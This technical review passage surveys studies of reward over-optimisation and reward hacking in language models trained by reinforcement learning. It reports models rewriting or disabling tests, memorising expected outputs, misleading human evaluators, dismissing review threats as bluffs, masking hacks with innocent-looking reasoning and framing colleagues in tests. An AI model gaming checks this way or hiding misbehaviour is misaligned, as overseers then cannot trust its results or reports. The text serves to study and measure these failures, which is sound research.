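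A run whose gold score ended below its starting level would rule out any error that is independent of quality. If the error were independent, answers grouped by their error would have the same average quality in every group. Within a group the error is the same, so a higher proxy score would mean a better answer. Best-of-n and tilting both favour higher scores, so neither could lower the average quality. With a gold model, an experimenter could check directly whether the error depends on the answer by shuffling the errors between answers to the same prompt, as in the notebook control, and seeing whether the fall in gold score disappears.

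The same kind of test counts against the simulation with a single rare exploit, because an exploit with one fixed probability makes the true reward fall far too suddenly. With p = 0.001, the true reward peaks at 2.09 near n = 80, where d is 1.84. A curve of the form d(α − βd) with that peak would still be at 1.88 when n reaches 1,000, but the simulation's true reward has fallen to −0.07 by then.

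Letting the exploit's probability vary between prompts makes the true reward fall more gently, which is closer to the fitted form. If a third of prompts have p = 0.01, a third 0.001 and a third 0.0001, the average true reward peaks at about 1.65 near n = 32 and drops to 0.22 at n = 1,000. The fitted form would give 1.17 there, so the fall is still too steep. A wider spread of probabilities, or exploits that do less harm, might close the rest of the gap. Gao's team note that the gold scores for individual questions don't follow the clean trend of the average, so a notebook that simulates one prompt shouldn't be expected to match a curve averaged over many.

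After ruling out independent Gaussian noise as the sole cause, the team interpret the two coefficients separately. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they treat the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope as a measure of regressional Goodhart, or selecting for noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this interpretation, the lower β of larger proxies means that they are more robust.

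That is plausible, but no experiment in the paper separates the two effects. The paper says causal Goodhart should look like the regressional kind, so α could include both. It also says that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit. That can only be true of the formula, because a reward model that accepts inputs of limited length has a lowest possible score.

Gao et al. (2022) also warn that their results may not transfer. Nearly all of them come from one setting, although the curves on WebGPT looked similar. The proxy and the reward model that replaces the human judge may also be more alike than a reward model and a person are. The experiments don't cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because Gao et al. judged their models too weak to do this. They expected that the scaling laws might break down once models could.

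### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model. DPO raises the policy's probability of giving preferred answers, and lowers its probability of giving rejected ones, relative to the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In place of the gold model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

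The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a loose limit on divergence, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao's PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao's team used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The rise and fall seems robust, but the logarithm in the PPO formula may not be.

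Rafailov and colleagues also used a toy to show how this can happen without a flawed reward model. There are three possible answers, and the data contains two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so satisfies DPO's objective. The objective therefore permits a policy that gives each a probability of one half, but also one that moves almost all the probability to the third answer, about which the data contains no information. In a slightly larger toy with a sequence of choices, the team trained a small network and found that all three methods did put substantial probability on sequences outside the data.

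### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao's team didn't find a clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) derives one from a toy model, then tests it with real reward models.

Their toy has a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

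σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The formula takes the smaller of two limits. The first comes from K. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations takes s²/2 nats, so K nats allow a shift of at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln N). The extra 1 in the formula covers the case in which no compared response is admissible.

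The next table gives the ceiling set by the data, in standard deviations of true reward.

| Comparisons | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 3.58 |

At p = 0.01, five hundred times as much data less than doubles the ceiling. The formula also gives a rule for how far to optimise. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 2.6 nats, or about 34 samples for best-of-n. With 300,000, it stops at 8.7 nats. Applying the rule to a real system requires a value for p, a stylised quantity that nobody has measured.

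The paper also proves that some set of comparisons and some proxy come within a constant factor of the ceiling. The construction compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, and the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. At p = 0.01, that means at least 80,000 comparisons, so the proof would not cover most of the range in the experiment.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, and compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten trained proxies, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the peak clearly grows much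 more slowly than either √M or M.

The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is weaker. For the same proxy, ln M explained 99.0%, and a paired test found no significant difference between the two. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better, with 95.4% against 95.1%. Close results are expected because the two formulas have almost the same shape for M between 600 and 300,000. When scaled to agree at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noise-free labels, the square root did fit the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. But with ten points and two free coefficients per fit, many other slow-growing formulas could fit well too.

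The experiment also varies the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributes 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. A proxy trained on only two prompts probably does badly on new ones for reasons that have little to do with the number of comparisons. Varying the number of prompts and the comparisons per prompt separately would show which of them accounts for the curve.

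Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-n, which selects from the reference policy's answers, and approximated tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. Neither method can produce an answer that the reference policy hasn't already written, whereas a trained policy can drift towards answers the reference policy would almost never give. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

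The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is what a perfectly calibrated designer would use. For any policy that relies only on those comparisons, the average proxy reward then equals the average true reward. Raising one therefore raises the other, and both level off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. This equality isn't guaranteed for an ordinary reward model, so optimisation can favour answers that the model scores too highly. The formula gives an upper bound on the true reward. A falling curve is consistent with that bound, but something the toy leaves out must cause the fall.

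### What a gold reward model cannot stand in for

The rise and fall also occurs when people are the judges, so it is not an artefact of using a model as the judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked people to compare summaries from policies that had optimised a reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The gold method reproduces that pattern at a low enough cost to measure it in detail.

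But a gold model makes mistakes too. Gao's paper includes some best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When n is 10, the selected answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. When n is 30,000, it is a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. This counts as an improvement in the experiment because the gold score is the true reward by definition.

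People also make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems where they could check correctness. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and gave human evaluators three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models got better at arguing for wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

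A gold model trained on such hurried judgements would probably have recorded an improvement too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not any gap between the labels and what people want.

A policy can also overfit the gold model if it keeps supplying labels throughout training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) guards against this by also scoring its policies with GPT-4, and treats a policy as hacked if its gold score improves while its GPT-4 evaluation gets worse. A second judge is a useful check if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Raychev and colleagues used models from a single family, Qwen3, for the policies, the proxies and the gold judge. Their gold judge agreed with 79% of the preferences implied by Reddit votes on stories written by people, but that doesn't establish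 its reliability on stories written by an optimised policy. They rechecked their main result with a larger judge, also from the Qwen family. According to the gold judge, the proxies that gave a verdict without reasoning had trained better policies, but the larger judge preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage had the same opening line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way. A notebook that gives each answer a fixed true reward can't detect this failure either, because the fault is the repetition across answers, not anything in a single answer.

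## Testing predictions on language models trained by reinforcement learning

A toy model is more useful if it can predict the results of a training run in advance. Most tests of these predictions use language models small enough to retrain many times. Many also use programming or arithmetic tasks, where a short program can replace the gold reward model and compute the true reward exactly.

### Predicting which reward model trains best

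The theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* implies that a reward model's errors do little harm if they concern answers that score below the policy's average, or answers that the policy almost never gives. The paper tests both predictions by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models. Three runs per combination give 156 runs in total. The optimiser was RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of the other samples for the same prompt. A separate reward model supplied the true reward.

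Developers usually rate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest. The paper's harm-aware version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the average proxy reward of the policy about to be trained. Suppose that average is 0.5, and a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The ranking is wrong, but it isn't counted as an error because policy gradient will tend to make both answers less likely. It would be counted if the rejected answer scored 0.7.

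Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. The trend was similar with other prompts, another gold reward model and a GPT model as judge. But the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, unrelated rankings produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a single value of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The repeated improvement over ordinary accuracy is better evidence, although all four language models shared the same 13 reward models.

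Giving less weight to comparisons between answers that the starting policy rarely produces worked less well and didn't consistently improve the forecast. This may be because training changes which answers are probable. The theory helps explain individual errors, but a developer choosing between real reward models still needs trial runs.

### When partial credit backfires

According to the same theory, a policy can stall on a common but mediocre answer, and partial credit can create such an answer. Suppose a reply has to satisfy two constraints, and the policy satisfies only the easier one 50% of the time, both 2% of the time and neither 48% of the time. If each satisfied constraint earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.27. The half-correct reply's logit then grows at 0.50 × 0.23 = 0.115 and the fully correct reply's at 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.015, about eight times more slowly. If only fully correct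 replies earn a reward, only the fully correct reply's logit grows.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Every prompt in a dataset carried the same two extra instructions, such as starting the reply with a verb. When the model initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, giving partial credit for following one instruction could lead it to learn only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially followed the two at similar rates, either reward tended to teach it both.

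In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both instructions quickly under partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Sampling may explain some of these failures. With exact gradients, a fully correct reply with a 2% probability contributes to every update, but when replies are sampled in groups of 16, 72% of groups contain no such reply. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every reply in those groups scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. A notebook with exact gradients will therefore make all-or-nothing rewards look better than they are.

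### An exploit that works on every problem

In the earlier notebook with a pass-or-fail test, the exploit could never displace the correct program. But Khalifa and colleagues saw an exploit displace correct programs in Countdown-Code, their arithmetic game with an editable test.

Khalifa's team first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The team then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) that passed by hacking. The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first, but most learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning.

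A notebook can represent the takeover if it lists strategies instead of answers. An exploit that disables the test passes on every problem, so its average proxy reward is 1. Honest solving earns only s, the share of problems that the model can solve. Under exponential tilting, the exploit overtakes honest solving at a strength of

ln( honest share / exploit share ) / (1 − s)

where the shares are those of the reference policy.

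| Exploit's starting share | Strength at takeover, s = 0.5 | Strength at takeover, s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 8.8 | 88 |
| One in a million | 27.6 | 276 |

The formula predicts earlier hacking when the starting share is higher, and later hacking when the model is better at the real task. Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the starting share by fine-tuning three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly in the 5% condition. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate reached about 80% in every condition, which fits a formula in which the starting share affects only the timing.

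For the same model, the share of hacks in the data mattered more than their number. Its hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on 15,599 examples that included about 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples that included 100.

The other results fit less well. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking in the 5% condition and around 50% in the others, whereas in the notebook the exploit always approaches 100% if s stays below 1. The notebook also doesn't explain the Llama-3.1-8B result. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

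Reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only if the model samples it. EleutherAI tried to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by direct reinforcement learning, and failed. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of drawing it. Tilting raises the exploit's probability even if it is never sampled, so a simulation based on tilting can predict that an exploit will take over when real training would never find it.

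### Hacking that stops and comes back

The formula's other input is how much reward honest work earns. Wu and Tang (2026) varied it in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where they used GRPO to train two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned 3 more. The models had permission to change the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so.

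Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five seeds. For about the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own solutions couldn't pass. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution passed.

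Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned from their honest attempts what counts as a passable output, which improved their later hacks. A notebook with three fixed strategies produces the same sequence without this learning. In the next table, the proxy reward is 0 for a failed rewrite, 0.2 on average for an honest attempt and 1 for a successful rewrite.

| Tilting strength | Failed rewrite | Honest attempt | Successful rewrite |
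|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 74.8% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 16.5% | 82.0% |

Attempts to rewrite the tests fall from 40% to 25% and then rise to 84%. Failed rewrites quickly disappear, while successful ones start from a very small share and take time to become common. The three phases are therefore weak evidence that honest work improved the hacking.

The evidence about what causes the return to hacking is stronger, because Wu and Tang intervened by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase in both models. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Both results agree with the formula.

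In the notebook, the successful rewrite has to be on the list from the start. The experiment does not show whether the models could already write it on very rare occasions before training or only became able to during training. Sampling many thousands of answers from the original models would help settle this.

### Reasoning about the test before exploiting it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that come before hacking. They trained open models with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes, and the true reward came from a complete suite. For their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The true reward therefore rose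 and fell in a real training run as it did in the notebooks.

At regular checkpoints, the model answered three questions about a fixed set of solutions: whether a solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers. The scores for correctness crossed a set threshold near step 27, those for acceptance by the test near step 47, and those for explaining the exploit near step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164.

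The three scores together predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. In a bandit with two strategies, the current hacking rate fully determines later hacking. Language models can evidently differ in ways that affect later hacking but don't yet show in the rate.

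Beigi and colleagues also replaced the flawed test with the complete one at step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model answered the three questions as well as before. After 80 steps with the complete test, they restored the flawed one. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had first taken 164 steps to develop. They consider this quick return consistent with the model having kept its ability to exploit the test.

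The speed may have a simpler explanation, because the exploit restarts from a share of 3%, which may be well above its original share. In a bandit with two strategies and ordinary policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 3% reaches 25% about 7.5 times sooner than one that starts at 0.4%, so an original hacking rate of 0.4% would be enough to explain the difference. Intervening inside the network gives better evidence that the ability matters. Removing the internal signals associated with the three scores lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing control signals did. It also made more answers fail outright, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a remedy without side effects.

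### Sudden changes with capability

The hacking rate at the end of training was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, but three sizes can't establish a threshold, and steady growth with the logarithm of model size explains the results just as well. The rate rises by 60 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the smaller two models and by 56 between the larger two.

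Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported sudden changes before these experiments, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level, which Pan and colleagues described as a challenge for monitoring.

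A gradual gain in ability can cause a sharp drop. If an exploit needs ten steps in a row to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. A notebook author can add such a chain in one line, but the number of steps determines how sharp the change looks, so that number has to come from a real exploit.

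### Longer searches and larger programs

Researchers can also study optimisation in agents that search for a solution at test time, while their models stay unchanged. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The paper measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

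The best-known figure from Zhao and colleagues describes how the gap grows with program size, though it is easy to misread as a result about the number of search steps. For every tenfold increase in program size, measured on a reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap, not the average, grows by 27 or 28 percentage points. The fit has an R² of only 0.21. Zhao and colleagues give no growth rate for search steps. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th percentile often grew as the search went on, but the pattern varied with the agent and the search method. These results support the modest prediction that more search doesn't remove the gap, but they don't establish a law for how the gap grows with steps.

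One run closely matches best-of-n. An agent asked to write a compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that had memorised the expected outputs and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search selected by visible score, so it kept the memorising program.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, which could mean that the task was too hard. The measure therefore mixes reward hacking with ordinary failure. This may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps here, while Pan and colleagues' stronger agents often did worse on the true reward. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. In a notebook that models extra tests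 as a reduction in proxy error, the gap would have shrunk in both cases.

### A model that reasons about its grader

A bandit's policy is a table of probabilities that only training updates can change, whereas a language model can also respond to information about scoring in its prompt. *Physics of RL*, which builds a mathematical toy model of when reasoning about reward should emerge, points out that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. In the limiting case, which is the only one a bandit can represent, the model memorises a good action for every training environment.

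OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* isolates this behaviour. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number, but a stray field suggests that the grader rewards the opposite. A late checkpoint from capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released version of o3. The late checkpoint didn't follow the hint when the field's name suggested something to minimise, such as a cost.

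Warnings helped only partly. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. When told about the review, it often reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

One reader argued in the comments that a model hiding a long-term goal would avoid such an obvious hack, so the behaviour points to a simple pursuit of reward. One of the experimenters replied that the model's reasoning is too convoluted to tell which explanation is right. The experiment still shows that behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its grader. Neither reward in a notebook simulation captures this dependence.

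Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) quantified this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does, so rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

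The gap tended to grow between early and late checkpoints of an o3 training run. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders reward honesty. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, so a sizeable gap can exist without hacking training. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model can hack through a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward.

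### Exploits that nobody listed

Simulations with a fixed list of exploits do correctly predict that a policy will switch to the next best exploit on the list when developers remove the one it uses. Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes during training, and 85–91% of the remaining hacks then used the open one.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable programming environments. One environment ran tests in many different ways, and the researchers believed no single exploit could defeat them all, but both models found one. A notebook based on the researchers' own list of exploits would have left it out.

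The list of exploits can also be too long. The trained models missed exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov thought were obvious, often because the models tried one idea and stopped. A notebook that included those exploits would have overstated the danger, at least for these models and this amount of training.

### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

A bandit covers a single decision, so it can't show whether hacking spreads to unrelated tasks. The main evidence that it does comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how models in that study learned to hack in Anthropic's real training environments and later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov list sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors among the results. They report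 that three measures worked against this misbehaviour: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which presents hacking as acceptable during training.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt described three hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most strengths of the KL penalty. In another setting, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention the hacks. The two Olmo models learned to hack in this setting, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

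Misbehaviour beyond reward hacking varied across tests and runs. One test measured how often a model would frame a colleague. After training on the documents, the two runs of Olmo 7B did so 65% and 39% of the time, and the two runs of Olmo 32B did so 25% and 15% of the time. On most other tests, the rates for these runs were 10% or lower. Training on the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so hacking cannot have caused all the misbehaviour.

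Golechha and colleagues also found an effect of the KL penalty that bandit simulations don't predict. Under a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to hack, but it more often wrote in its reasoning that it was solving the problem. A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning, so a hack that follows ordinary-looking reasoning departs less from the original model's text than one that is openly planned. In a bandit, each answer has a single probability and no separate reasoning, so the penalty can't have this effect. Without the penalty, Golechha's team saw more misbehaviour beyond the hack itself, and they suggest that the penalised model may have memorised the hack.

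Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking barely spread to other misbehaviour. Their models hacked reliably and carried some of the hacking over to new environments, but they scored near zero on the six misbehaviour tests that Anthropic had used, except for one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. When told emphatically during training never to hack, the models obeyed briefly and then resumed hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov used neither synthetic documents nor a KL penalty, and their environments were more varied than Golechha's. Both models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on suitable examples.

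The three studies differ in their models, their environments and what the models were told about hacking, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the spread. In the earlier equation for shared features, an update to one answer can raise another's logit, but anyone writing a toy simulation would have to make up how similar hacking a test is to framing a colleague.

### When the true score is in doubt

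In a notebook simulation, the author always knows the true reward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not have that certainty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

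| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

When a model cheats on a task, its true score for that task is unknown, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Suppose a model honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator discards the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of its three estimates robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

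In a toy simulation, a fall in the exploit's share always means less hacking, but with a real model it can also mean that more of the hacking goes undetected. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but it would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### An order of tests after the notebook

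The cheapest tests should come first, because each can show that the next isn't worth running.

1. **Sample the untrained model.** The researcher draws several thousand answers to real prompts and scores them with the proxy and the best available true measure. This gives the exploit's starting share and the honest success rate. If the notebook's exploit can't earn more on average than honest work, the inquiry into that exploit can end. Seeing no exploits among 3,000 answers isn't enough, since their share could still be as high as 0.1%. If the real exploits differ from the invented ones, the researcher should rebuild the notebook around them.

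2. **Select before training.** The researcher applies best-of-n to the same answers. If the true score falls as n grows, the proxy has already failed, and its developer should repair it before paying for a training run. If the notebook predicted a rise, its proxy error is wrong. A rising score only justifies moving on, since reinforcement learning can reach answers that selection can't.

3. **Train a small model where the true reward is exact.** This takes several seeds, a control run with the loophole closed, and enough steps to pass the predicted takeover. If the control deteriorates too, the training setup needs fixing first. If nobody sees hacking, the logs show whether the model ever sampled the exploit. If it didn't, the run hasn't tested the prediction, and the researcher can add a known share of examples and repeat it. If the model sampled the exploit often but the exploit died out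 against the prediction, the notebook's rewards or optimiser are wrong.

4. **Change the supposed cause.** Khalifa's team varied the share of hacks in the data, and Wu and Tang varied the supply of honest reward. The researcher should write down the expected direction first. If the effect goes the other way across seeds, the proposed mechanism has failed and this line of inquiry should end. Matching a curve's shape can't replace this step, as the three fixed strategies that reproduced the three phases show.

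5. **Move to a larger model and a less controlled environment.** At this stage somebody has to read the answers, because automatic counts find only the hacks that people have listed. A new exploit sends the work back to the first step. If the result disappears in another family of models, the claim has to name the family where it holds. The researcher should also score cheated runs as failures, as successes and as missing. If the conclusion depends on that choice, the experiment hasn't reached one.

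6. **Look for effects on unrelated tasks.** The trained model needs comparison with the original and with a copy trained in the same way without the loophole. If it behaves no worse than both, the claim should stay within the training task. If it does behave worse, the next experiment should vary what the model knew about the hacks before training, because the published studies disagree and none of them varied that alone.
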